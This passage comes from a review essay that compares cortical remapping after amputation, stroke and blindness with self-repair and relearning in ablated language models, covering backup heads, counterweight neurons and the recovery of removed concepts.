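| An existing response grows stronger | 6 | 9 | Index → middle |
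| The patch acquires a new response | 0 | 6 | Index → middle |

Only the last row is a takeover in the usual sense, but a map of winners looks the same in all three cases.

*Against cortical reorganisation* describes a 2022 experiment in which Wesselink and colleagues numbed the index finger of human volunteers with a nerve block and mapped the hand with fMRI. The neighbouring fingers appeared to invade the index finger's patch of cortex. But when the researchers reanalysed the scans from before the block, leaving out the index finger, they got a statistically identical map.

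This shows that the method can produce an apparent takeover by itself, but not that nothing happened in the monkeys, which lived with their injuries for months. Most of the median nerve's territory responded to other skin immediately after the cut, which fits unmasking, because new connections can't grow that fast. But at first the neurons there responded to large, overlapping areas of skin, and these areas took weeks or months to shrink into an orderly map. A labelling rule can't explain this gradual change. Makin and Krakauer accept that not all remapping is an artefact, and attribute the gradual tuning to ordinary changes in the strength of existing connections.

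The face's spread into the hand's territory in the cortex probably results mainly from a change below the cortex. Signals from the hand and face travel through separate relay stations in the brainstem, but after injury the face signals seem to cross over there and reach the cortex by the hand's old route. When researchers silenced the hand's relay station in injured monkeys, the face responses in the hand territory disappeared, but silencing the cortex's own face territory did not remove them.

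The extra territory also doesn't seem to improve touch. People who have lost a finger don't detect fainter touches or finer detail with the neighbouring fingers.

### Three conditions for reorganization

Makin and Krakauer define reorganization strictly, requiring a new input (or, in motor cortex, a new output), a new computation, and behaviour that uses both. In their view, even the surgically rewired ferrets did not meet this definition. They conclude that reorganization in this sense "does not exist" at any age. In their account, the brain recovers by strengthening connections and abilities that existed before the injury. Because they include infancy, they also reject the idea that young cortex is pluripotent, meaning able to take on a wide range of unrelated functions.

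A brain could change a great deal without meeting all of these demanding conditions, so asking which ones a case meets is more informative than asking whether it counts as reorganization.

### Recovery after a stroke

A stroke kills neurons, so if the lost function returns, other neurons must be responsible. Zeiger, Marosi and colleagues (2021), in *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits*, tested whether neighbouring neurons take over. They gave mice a small stroke that destroyed the barrel for whisker C1, and recorded from neurons in the nearby barrel for whisker D3 before and after the stroke.

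Before the stroke, 32.6% of the upper-layer neurons in the D3 barrel responded to the D3 whisker, and 13.9% responded to the C1 whisker. The share responding to C1 fell below 2% within five days of the stroke and was still below its original level after a month. It should have risen if neighbouring cortex had taken over. In other mice, the researchers used a genetic method that permanently labels active neurons, and two months after the stroke they again found no increase in the number of neurons responding to C1.

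As a form of rehabilitation, they then plucked every whisker on that side except C1 for a month after the stroke, much as a therapist makes a patient use the weaker arm. The share of nearby neurons that responded to C1 returned to its original level with or without plucking, but did not exceed it. Plucking made the responses more reliable. These neurons responded to 23.2% of the whisker stimulations before the stroke and to 30.8% of them 13 days after it. In the unplucked mice, reliability fell.

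The takeover theory predicts a net gain in neurons that respond to C1, and there was none, although some neurons could have gained a response while others lost it. Adult neurons can still change their preferences. In mice without a stroke, plucking whiskers makes upper-layer neurons shift towards the whiskers that remain. Zeiger and colleagues cite evidence that strokes impair this kind of plasticity, and caution that other cortical areas may behave differently. An earlier study of the limb area found a small group of neurons with broader tuning after a stroke, although its before and after measurements came from different mice.

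Movement can also recover whether the motor map expands or shrinks. Randolph Nudo's group gave squirrel monkeys small strokes in the hand area of the motor cortex. Monkeys that trained intensively regained their dexterity in three to four weeks, and the region where electrical stimulation moved the fingers and wrist expanded. In an earlier experiment without training, the finger region next to the stroke shrank, but the monkeys still recovered in about two months.

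In two other monkeys, researchers destroyed the whole hand area of the primary motor cortex, and the animals recovered considerably over about four months. Disabling the premotor areas in front of the primary motor cortex then brought the deficit back, but silencing what was left of the primary motor cortex did not. The premotor areas have their own hand maps, so they resemble the backup attention heads that copy names once the regular heads are removed. This evidence is more direct than evidence from a map because it shows which tissue the recovered behaviour depended on.

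### Three people before and after amputation

Many amputees still feel their missing fingers and can try to move them. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) followed three adults who were about to have an arm amputated for medical reasons. They scanned each person twice before surgery and again three and six months after it. They also scanned one participant a year and a half after surgery and another five years after.

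In the scanner, the participants tapped individual fingers, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After surgery they attempted the same finger movements with the phantom hand. These attempts made muscles in the remaining part of the arm contract and activated the cortex in a way that imagining the movement did not.

For each finger, the correlation between the activity patterns before surgery and six months after was between 0.68 and 0.91, within the range for 16 people with both arms scanned over a similar period. A decoder trained to recognize fingers from the scans before surgery also recognized the phantom fingers. At the last scan it was right 90% of the time for the first person (after a year and a half), 67% for the second (after five years) and 89% for the third (after six months), all significantly above chance. Lip activity did not spread into the hand territory. The maps also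 resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier.

By the last scan, the patterns for different fingers had become harder to tell apart in two of the three people. Six months after surgery, two of the three also had less distinct finger patterns for the missing hand, relative to the other hand, than controls did. These losses were small, and the researchers did not correct these comparisons for the number of tests. Long gaps between scans can also lower a decoder's accuracy, and the person with the lowest score had limited control of the hand even before surgery. Three people is a small sample, but earlier studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not show what an individual's map had looked like before amputation.

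Two other findings support this. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) found maps of individual missing fingers decades after amputation. When researchers electrically stimulated the hand area of the cortex in a paralysed man who had lost feeling in his hand, he felt touch only on that hand. The rest of his brain evidently still interpreted activity in that area as coming from the hand.

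Askham (2025), in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, reports several objections from the neuroscientist Ben Godde. Godde agrees that losing an input unmasks existing connections, but argues that this is a form of functional reorganization because it changes how neurons respond. He points out that the amputation study used movement commands to map the cortex, while the monkey experiments used touch, so the two might measure different things. He also suggests that the participants' damaged arms may have changed the map before the first scan by sending less input to the cortex.

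Makin, who led the amputation study, replied that moving the lips also activates touch receptors, and that the lip map did not shift. This is a good answer for the lips but not for the hand, since a phantom finger has no touch receptors. An earlier change is harder to rule out, although hand activity before surgery was normal compared with the controls.

The human and monkey results may be compatible. The monkey experiments tested only the surviving skin, so they could not have detected a lasting map of the missing finger. A patch of cortex could keep that map and also respond to the finger's neighbours. The disagreement matters for treatment because some therapies for phantom limb pain try to reverse a takeover of the missing limb's cortex by other body parts. Hunter Schone, the study's first author, told Askham that trying to reverse the takeover is futile if it never happened.

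### Language and mathematics in the visual cortex of blind people

People born blind provide the strongest case against Makin and Krakauer's argument, because they never had visual input, whereas the amputees had used their hands for years before losing them.

Some of the evidence from blindness fits their view quite well. The area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. An area that responds selectively to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds when blind people feel the shape of a hand. These areas seem to keep their usual function but get the information from another sense.

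Experiments on deaf cats provide causal evidence for this idea. In three cats deafened soon after birth, researchers cooled an auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds, which temporarily switched it off. The cats could then barely locate things by sight on the side opposite the cooled area, while hearing cats could still do so after the same cooling. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not impair the deaf cats' vision. Cooling a visual area left both groups unable to do the visual task, so the deaf cats' auditory cortex had not replaced their visual cortex.

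The same explanation is harder to apply to language, because the visual cortex has no obvious visual job that resembles grammar. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of the occipital cortex, the region at the back of the brain that contains V1 and many other visual areas. In people born blind, parts of it respond more strongly to meaningful words and to grammatically complex sentences, and people with stronger responses tend to do better on grammar tests. Other parts respond to spoken mathematics, and their responses vary with its difficulty. Similar language tasks don't activate the visual cortex of sighted people.

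Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, use blindness to argue that young cortex can take on a wide range of functions. Xiao and colleagues explain that, on this view, an area's function depends on the information it receives during development, which in turn depends on its connections. Signals from the eyes normally dominate the occipital cortex. Without them, signals from the networks for language and reasoning may dominate instead, and the area develops related functions. If so, the effect should be stronger in people born blind than in people who lost their sight as adults. Studies of spoken language and mathematics have found this difference.

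Makin and Krakauer reply that activity alone doesn't show that the cortex has a new input or performs a new computation. The brain might be amplifying weak signals that reach the visual cortex in everyone. They also point to children who had dense cataracts from birth and gained sight through surgery, some as late as age 12. These children could see something immediately and were susceptible to common visual illusions, so other functions had not displaced their visual circuits. But this doesn't rule out that the cortex had also acquired another function while they were blind.

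A stronger test is to disrupt the occipital cortex and see whether language ability declines. When researchers did this with magnetic pulses through the skull, blind people made twice as many errors reading Braille. In another experiment, pulses over V1 impaired their processing of word meanings. Makin and Krakauer object that the effects of such pulses spread to connected areas, so the experiments can't establish what V1 itself contributes.

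Xiao and colleagues accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganization in the strict sense, but doubt that amplifying existing signals could produce responses that depend on the task and its difficulty. That is a fair challenge, but an area can inherit such selectivity from its inputs. If the language areas send signals to the occipital cortex, activity there could rise with the complexity of a sentence even if the occipital cortex does not help to understand it. The scans therefore show selectivity, while the evidence for specialization comes mainly from the experiments with magnetic pulses.

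### Are the connections there at birth?

If blindness amplifies existing connections, those connections should be present in newborns. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 blindfolded sighted adults, 30 blind adults and 475 infants about two weeks old. It measured functional connectivity, which is how closely the activity of two areas rises and falls together, while participants had no task. The study tested whether visual areas were coupled more strongly with prefrontal cortex, which supports language and reasoning, or with the areas for hearing, touch and movement.

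| Measure | Sighted adults | Blind adults | Infants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest coupling of visual areas beyond V1 | Hearing, touch and movement | Prefrontal cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
| Strongest coupling of V1 | Hearing, touch and movement | Prefrontal cortex | Nearly balanced |
| Preference for prefrontal cortex in the same hemisphere | Weak or absent | Strong | Similar to sighted adults |
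| Visual areas paired with prefrontal areas that share their function in blind adults | Weakly | Strongly | Not clearly |

Across all the measured connections of the visual areas beyond V1, the infants' connectivity pattern correlated at 0.72 with that of blind adults and at 0.52 with that of sighted adults. Vision therefore seems to shift the connectivity of these areas away from prefrontal cortex as a child develops. The shift must take longer than a few weeks, because the pattern did not differ in infants who had been exposed to light for longer.

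These results partly support both sides. The coupling with prefrontal cortex exists soon after birth, so blindness probably isn't needed to create that input. But the strong preference for one hemisphere and the pairing of language areas with language areas seem to develop later, as the pluripotency argument predicts. Tian and colleagues warn that infants may only appear to lack this pairing because the relevant areas lie in slightly different places in their brains. Functional connectivity also doesn't prove that two areas are directly connected, since a third area could drive both.

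### Language after a stroke around birth

A large stroke around birth destroys part of the cortex, whereas blindness leaves it in place. In adults, a stroke in the left hemisphere's language areas often impairs language permanently, but a child who has a similar stroke around birth can develop language in the right hemisphere.

Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody*, studied 13 people who had large left-hemisphere strokes around birth, along with 11 healthy siblings. The researchers had previously found that sentences activated right-hemisphere areas that mirror the usual language areas on the left. The stroke participants had language in the normal range and were 95.2% accurate at judging whether simple spoken descriptions were correct, compared with 97.5% for the siblings.

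In a healthy adult, those right-hemisphere areas help to recognize emotion in a speaker's voice. To estimate how much the two functions would overlap if language simply moved across, the researchers flipped each sibling's sentence activity from left to right and compared it with the activity for emotion. The actual overlap in the stroke group was smaller in both the frontal and temporal lobes, and neither function occupied less space than usual. The two therefore sat side by side, mostly in separate tissue. However, the scans were designed to isolate areas that respond more strongly to emotional speech, so they would have missed tissue that serves both functions equally.

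The right hemisphere's ability to support language has a basis in the healthy brain. *A Weak Shadow of Early Life Language Processing Persists* (Martin, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues, 2022) compared 39 healthy children aged 4 to 13 with 14 young adults. Right-hemisphere activity during language is much weaker in adults than in children, so the usual statistical thresholds tend to hide it. The researchers therefore selected equal numbers of the most active voxels on each side. The layout on the right mirrored that on the left in both adults and children.

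This supports Makin and Krakauer's claim that recovery builds on an existing capacity. But adults keep the same layout and still recover poorly, so recovery can't depend only on where that capacity is located. It presumably also depends on how strong the capacity is, or how easily experience can change it.

The 13 participants' good language outcomes do not represent the full range of outcomes after a stroke around birth. None of them had chronic epilepsy or another neurological disorder. Makin and Krakauer note that most children who have such strokes develop lifelong disabilities, which can affect movement, thinking and behaviour, and that one study found language deficits after damage to either hemisphere. Martin and colleagues also did not test whether language and emotion interfere with each other under more demanding conditions.

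### Vision after childhood surgery

Surgeons sometimes remove part of one hemisphere to treat a child's epilepsy when drugs have failed. Liu, Granovetter and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex*, scanned five people after this surgery. Three had lost the part of the left hemisphere where the word area normally forms, and all three had a word area on the right instead.

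One of the three patients had scans before and after surgery. Before the operation, when she was 13, the researchers could not detect word-selective regions in her right frontal or temporal lobe. The frontal region became detectable just before she turned 14, and the temporal region when she was 15. Her right-hemisphere word regions distinguished words from other categories less clearly than the corresponding left-hemisphere regions in healthy people. The other two patients' right-hemisphere word regions were normal by this measure. Liu and colleagues also found that words and faces competed over time for space in the remaining visual cortex.

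A normal-looking scan does not guarantee normal vision. *Functional Resilience of the Neural Visual Recognition System Post-Pediatric Occipitotemporal Resection* (Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues, 2024) compared nine people who had lost the visual recognition areas of one hemisphere in childhood with 12 people who had had surgery elsewhere in the brain and 21 who had had none. One measure was repetition suppression, the drop in a region's activity when the same picture appears repeatedly. If different faces produce a larger response than one repeated face, the region must be distinguishing between individual faces.

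The intact hemisphere of the nine patients responded normally to faces, objects and words, and showed normal repetition suppression. Yet the patients recognized faces and objects less accurately than the other groups. Their word recognition was not measurably worse, although nine people are too few to rule out a small loss. In an earlier study by the same group, 39 people who had surgery on a whole hemisphere in childhood averaged 85% on tests of word and face recognition, compared with 92% for controls. Granovetter and colleagues conclude that normal recognition needs both hemispheres. The scans may also be too coarse to detect what is wrong in the remaining hemisphere.

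These outcomes seem better than those of the 64 adults with strokes at the back of the brain, two thirds of whom had a lasting deficit. But the groups differ in more than age, because epilepsy can disturb a region for years before surgery. Some functions may therefore have begun to move before the operation.

### How far the answer depends on age, loss and definition

No single case clearly meets all three of Makin and Krakauer's conditions.

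| Case | New input? | New computation? | Does behaviour depend on the change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nerve or finger loss in adults | Mostly unmasking | No evidence | No benefit to neighbouring fingers |
| Arm amputation in adults | No sign from the lips | No evidence | No evidence |
| Loss of one barrel in adult mice | No net gain of responsive neurons | No evidence | Not established |
| Blindness from birth | Probably present in weaker form at birth | Possible for language and mathematics | Some evidence from magnetic pulses |
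| Left-hemisphere stroke around birth | Probably not | Probably an existing ability that grew stronger | Very likely |
| Removal of the left word area in childhood | Unclear | A word area on the right, where most people have none | Likely |

Age affects how cortex responds to injury or loss of input, but not uniformly. Closing one eye changes V1 considerably during the early critical period but has a much smaller effect in an adult cat. Even a few days may matter. *Somatotopic Organization of the Ventroposterior Nucleus of the Thalamus in Macaque Monkeys* describes infant monkeys with spinal cord injuries. Injuries on the third and fifth days after birth led to nearly normal touch maps. In a monkey injured on the ninth day, most of the deprived neurons did not respond to touch anywhere on the body. With so few animals, however, differences between the injuries could also explain this result.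 People who become blind later in life can still develop some specific responses in the visual cortex, including responses to voice identity.

The outcome also depends on what is lost. When cortex loses only its input, the tissue and its outward connections survive, and the tissue can keep its old role for decades, as the hand area does in adults. When the tissue is lost, only other tissue can restore the function. In the clearest cases, that other tissue already had a related role, like the premotor areas in monkeys or the right-hemisphere language areas in children.

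Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "reorganization" means. Xiao and colleagues use "functional reorganization" for a change in what activates an area and which networks it works with. Blindness clearly causes reorganization in that sense, and Godde would also include the unmasking that follows the loss of a nerve. Under Makin and Krakauer's stricter definition, the most promising candidate is language processing in the visual cortex of people born blind, but researchers still have to show that the tissue computes something new and that understanding language depends on it. The stricter definition also leads to different advice for rehabilitation, which is to train surviving pathways instead of trying to give unrelated tissue a new function.

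## What networks do when parts are removed

An injured brain keeps learning, so what researchers measure weeks later mixes the immediate effect of the injury with whatever the brain has learned since. Researchers can separate the two in an artificial network. If they remove a part and test the network with its other weights frozen, any recovery must come from what the remaining parts already do. If they resume training after removing the part, the network can learn a new arrangement.

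### Self-repair in a frozen network

When researchers ablate a component of a frozen network, the output often degrades less than the component's contribution would suggest, an effect called self-repair. Wang and colleagues found it in GPT-2 small, where backup heads copied names after the regular name-copying heads were removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 2.57 before ablation. Removing the three regular heads lowered this margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

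McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw the same thing with whole layers in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so encourages redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then tested single heads on ordinary text in several model families. They defined

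self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect,

where the direct effect is what the head's own output adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Some of this repair comes from rescaling and requires no response from other components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by the smaller size enlarges everything that is left, including the other heads' support for the correct word. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this accounts for 30% of self-repair.

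Another self-repair mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If researchers remove the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which normally reduce the model's preference for the right name, work in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to them.

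Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. The repair of one head varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Different neurons were responsible on different prompts. In the case they examined most closely, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

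### An ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They think the parts that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal in the intact network.

Researchers asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer.

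Suppose a core neuron has an activity of 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 5, gives no indication of which statement the model has read. Any value v that an experimenter imposes on the neuron then corresponds to a dose:

λ = (v − midpoint) / (normal activity − midpoint).

On the true statement, a value of 8 is a dose of 1 (the intact network), 5 is a dose of 0 (the signal is gone), and 2 is a dose of −1 (the signal is inverted). Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5/3, or about −1.7, which pushes the model past the opposite answer instead of just removing the signal. For another pair, with activities of 6 and 5, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −11. An experimenter who sets the neuron to zero on every prompt therefore applies a different, unchosen dose to each pair.

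Next, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later part of the network contributed to the right answer at each dose. These parts were mostly single neurons, along with some directions within the output of a head or layer. The researchers replaced the part's activity with its activity on the partner statement, at the corresponding dose, and recorded how much the margin for the right answer fell. They found that the contribution approximately followed a straight line:

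E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly the part depends on that signal. Parts with a positive γ are relays, which pass the signal on, and parts with a negative γ are counterweights, which work against it.

Take a counterweight with own = +1 and γ = −3.

| Dose (λ) | Core signal | Contribution to the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
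| 1 | Intact | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| 0 | Removed | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| −1 | Inverted | 1 + 3 = +4 |

The part itself is unchanged in all three rows, with the same weights and the same values of own and γ. Someone who compared only the first two rows might still conclude that it had switched on to repair the damage, because it goes from hindering the right answer to helping it.

The counterweights in the real models are less dramatic. At the three doses, the fitted line gives contributions of about −0.94, −0.22 and +0.51 for one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, and −2.95, −1.79 and −0.63 for one in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the core's signal makes both neurons less harmful but not helpful, which still looks like compensation in the output.

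### How far the law holds

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly failed the statistical test.

The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model. This counts against a switch that stays off until the signal falls below some level. A curve through the same three points predicted the new measurements better, so the results don't show that the relationship is exactly linear. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer applies. Ordinary ablations can produce doses in that range. Replacing a core neuron's activity with its average produced doses as large as 5.1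 in either direction.

The weights partly predict the size of the slope. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each later part reads. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. Researchers could therefore estimate which parts are most strongly coupled to the core before ablating anything, but not whether a part would be a counterweight or a relay, because the measure has no sign. The measure also predicted how much a part mattered in the intact network about as well as it predicted the slope.

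The evidence comes mainly from one task, measured at a single token. The researchers also chose the later parts because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other parts of these models.

The Mary-and-John task was a fairer test, because Wang and colleagues had already identified most of the relevant heads. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope (−0.89), and the next steepest was −0.13.

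The other three heads didn't fit. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response, although both are listed as backup heads. The response of head 11.10 was curved, but it became nearly straight and almost four times as steep when the researchers also controlled head 10.7, through which 11.10 receives much of the signal. This explains why 11.10 was an exception, but it also means that a head's slope depends on which other heads the experimenter controls.

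Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their law wouldn't describe a part that is unconnected to the signal in the intact network and becomes active only after an ablation. They found no such part but did not rule one out.

### Looking for dormant backups

Gong and colleagues start from the idea of such dormant parts. Suppose head B writes the answer only if head A has failed to. Ablating B alone has no effect, just as ablating an irrelevant head has none, so no test of single heads in the intact network can tell the two apart. Gong and colleagues therefore score each head by

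its effect when ablated after A is gone − its effect when ablated with A present.

In GPT-2 small, this score separated the eight known backup heads from the others with an accuracy of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact network reached 0.67. The result depended on which heads were removed, since accuracy fell to about 0.40 when the researchers removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. They also confirmed that the backups matter by holding the backup heads at their normal output after removing the regular ones, which reduced the margin by another 0.57 logits.

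However, their measurements don't fit complete dormancy, because the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before any ablation and contributed more as the researchers removed one, two and then three regular heads. Rushing and Nanda had also noticed that these heads copy names in ordinary text. The results can be explained at least as well by a response that is always present and grows as the signal falls as by a switch. But Ahmad and colleagues found only shallow slopes for most of the backup heads, so their law explains head 10.7 better than it explains the backup heads.

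Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuits that four models use to distinguish living things from objects, then repeated the search on what was left and found almost nothing that could do the task. The search looked for compact circuits, so it could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

### Larger models repair less

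Compressing a model also damages its parts, by storing weights less precisely (quantization) or deleting components (pruning). Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked how much of that damage self-repair hides, and whether the answer depends on a model's size. They used the Mary-and-John task and six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order. For each ablation they split the result exactly:

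loss at the output = contribution removed − released suppression − backup response − effect of rescaling.

"Released suppression" is how much less copy-suppression heads subtract from the right answer. The backup response is the net change in all the other components. The last term is the division by the stream's size.

When the ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model compensated for about 0.55, so its margin ended slightly higher than before. The same removal lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's margin by about 0.38. Much of the difference comes from suppression. In the intact small model, the copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 logits from the margin, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so the small model could regain much more when that suppression weakened.

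The researchers also ablated heads worth roughly 0.8 logits in each model on new prompts. They then repeated the ablation while holding some of the remaining heads at their normal output so that those heads could not compensate. A negative loss means that performance improved.

| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and copy-suppression heads held |
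| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models lost nothing, and the three larger ones lost between 54% and 68% of the removed contribution. The change looks more like a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. The larger models still have useful backup heads, since holding those heads fixed made the loss worse in every case. Their compensation is a smaller part of the net effect, possibly because other components change in the opposite direction.

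Larger models also tended to repair less of the damage from quantization. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of the important heads with only 4 bits each. The share of the damage that reached the output was 55% in the smallest model and 91% in the largest, though it did not rise steadily with size. A second model family, OPT, showed the same overall trend. When half of all the heads were pruned, repair shrank with model size if the pruning happened to hit many of the important heads, but otherwise followed no clear trend.

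A compression method that seems harmless in a small model may therefore damage a large one. The study covers only one narrow task, and it left the copy-suppression heads intact, though practical compression might damage them too. It also can't show how much repair varies between seeds, because it used only one training run at each size.

### What a frozen ablation says about importance

The change in loss after an ablation measures how much the network's output depends on a part, given the parts that remain. This dependence can be much smaller than the part's original contribution. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, someone judging the ablated heads by the output loss would conclude that they did nothing or were even slightly harmful.

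Rushing and Nanda think this is usually tolerable when the goal is to find a circuit. Researchers then only have to decide whether a part belongs to the circuit, and the most important parts tend to stand out even after some repair. Borderline parts are easier to misclassify. Comparing two networks is harder, because a head could contribute equally in both yet seem important only in the one that repairs less. It would be better to report the head's direct contribution alongside the loss, and also to ablate the head together with its likely backups.

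The dose matters too. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, Han and colleagues used a dose of −1 in their main ablations, which swapped in activity from the other version of a problem. Their milder ablations, which swapped in average activity, usually had a dose near 0, so the two experiments tested different things.

### When training continues

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to pick out names of people, places and organizations. They ranked all the neurons in each model by how selectively they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and trained the model again on the same task.

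In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, the score for recognizing names (F1, which runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. The neurons most selective for place names had been concentrated in layer 6, the last layer, but after retraining they were most concentrated in layer 4. Many of the neurons that took on the concept had already responded to something related. For example, one that had responded to words like "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

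The speed of recovery is striking, but the experiment is weaker evidence about particular neurons. Removing any half of a network's neurons is drastic. In DistilGPT2, removing neurons at random lowered the score from 0.443 to 0.219, while removing the place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385, so the selected neurons were evidently not the ones this model needed most. Lo and colleagues also located the relearned concept by selectivity and did not ablate the new neurons, so they didn't show that the retrained model relied on them.

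Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, followed this up with a known circuit in GPT-2 small. Instead of deleting the circuit, they corrupted it by fine-tuning the model on Mary-and-John sentences that ended with the wrong name. After five passes, the margin for the right name had gone from 3.55 to −11.06, and head 9.9 was promoting the repeated name. When they retrained the model on correct sentences, the original mechanism returned in the original heads, stronger than before. They found the same pattern in a second task, choosing a later year.

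These two results are compatible. Chhabra and colleagues altered the heads' weights but left the heads in place, so training could restore them. Lo and colleagues zeroed the neurons, so other neurons had to take over much of their function.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that such recovery often draws on something left behind:

- *A forgotten language.* *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German, then on another language until the German was lost. The models relearned German faster than models that had never encountered it. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers.
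- *Deleted rules.* *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained networks on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer the networks took to relearn the missing rules, and the smaller their advantage over a network trained from scratch.
- *Names of fictional authors.* *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes a study in which a model had stopped producing certain authors' names. Fine-tuning it on similar questions about other authors brought the names back.

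The last case is especially convincing because the model could hardly have learned the missing names from questions about other people. By contrast, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) restored Van Gogh's style to image models by training a few added weights on pictures in that style. After erasure with the paper's own method, the style appeared in 1% of test images. Within 100 training steps it appeared in all of them, although the erased weights stayed frozen. The speed suggests that much of the relevant knowledge remained, but the training pictures also supplied the style directly.

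Recovery after retraining shows that a network can replace a part, but the part may still have been important before its removal. DistilBERT needed its place-name neurons, or at least that many neurons, until it was retrained to work without them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can also change which heads a circuit uses, even when none have been removed.

### Frozen networks and living brains

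Self-repair in a frozen network most resembles unmasking in adult cortex. In both, one part can appear to take over from another without any learning. But in the simplest form of unmasking, the weaker response stays the same and only ranks higher once the stronger one is gone, whereas a counterweight in the network changes its contribution because its input has changed.

Unlike a living brain, a frozen network cannot learn after it is damaged. Brain researchers can approximate this condition only by testing quickly, for example during a nerve block or while cooling a patch of cortex. Damage to a frozen network is also fully reversible. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) removed sets of attention heads so that models' stories resembled those of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 37 of its 54 cases, sparing any one head in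 the set was enough to prevent the resemblance. This is partly because the researchers had trimmed each set to the heads it needed, but it is still very unlike a stroke. The models' ability to answer questions was harder to restore. They typically answered 4 of 15 questions correctly when damaged, 5.5 with the best single head restored, and 8.5 when intact.

Retraining is closer to recovery from an early injury. Children who had a stroke around birth can develop language in right-hemisphere areas that already had some capacity for it, and DistilBERT relearned place names partly in neurons that had responded to similar words. The difference between Lo's and Chhabra's results has a rough counterpart in cortex, where tissue can keep its old role if it has lost only its input, but not if it has been destroyed.

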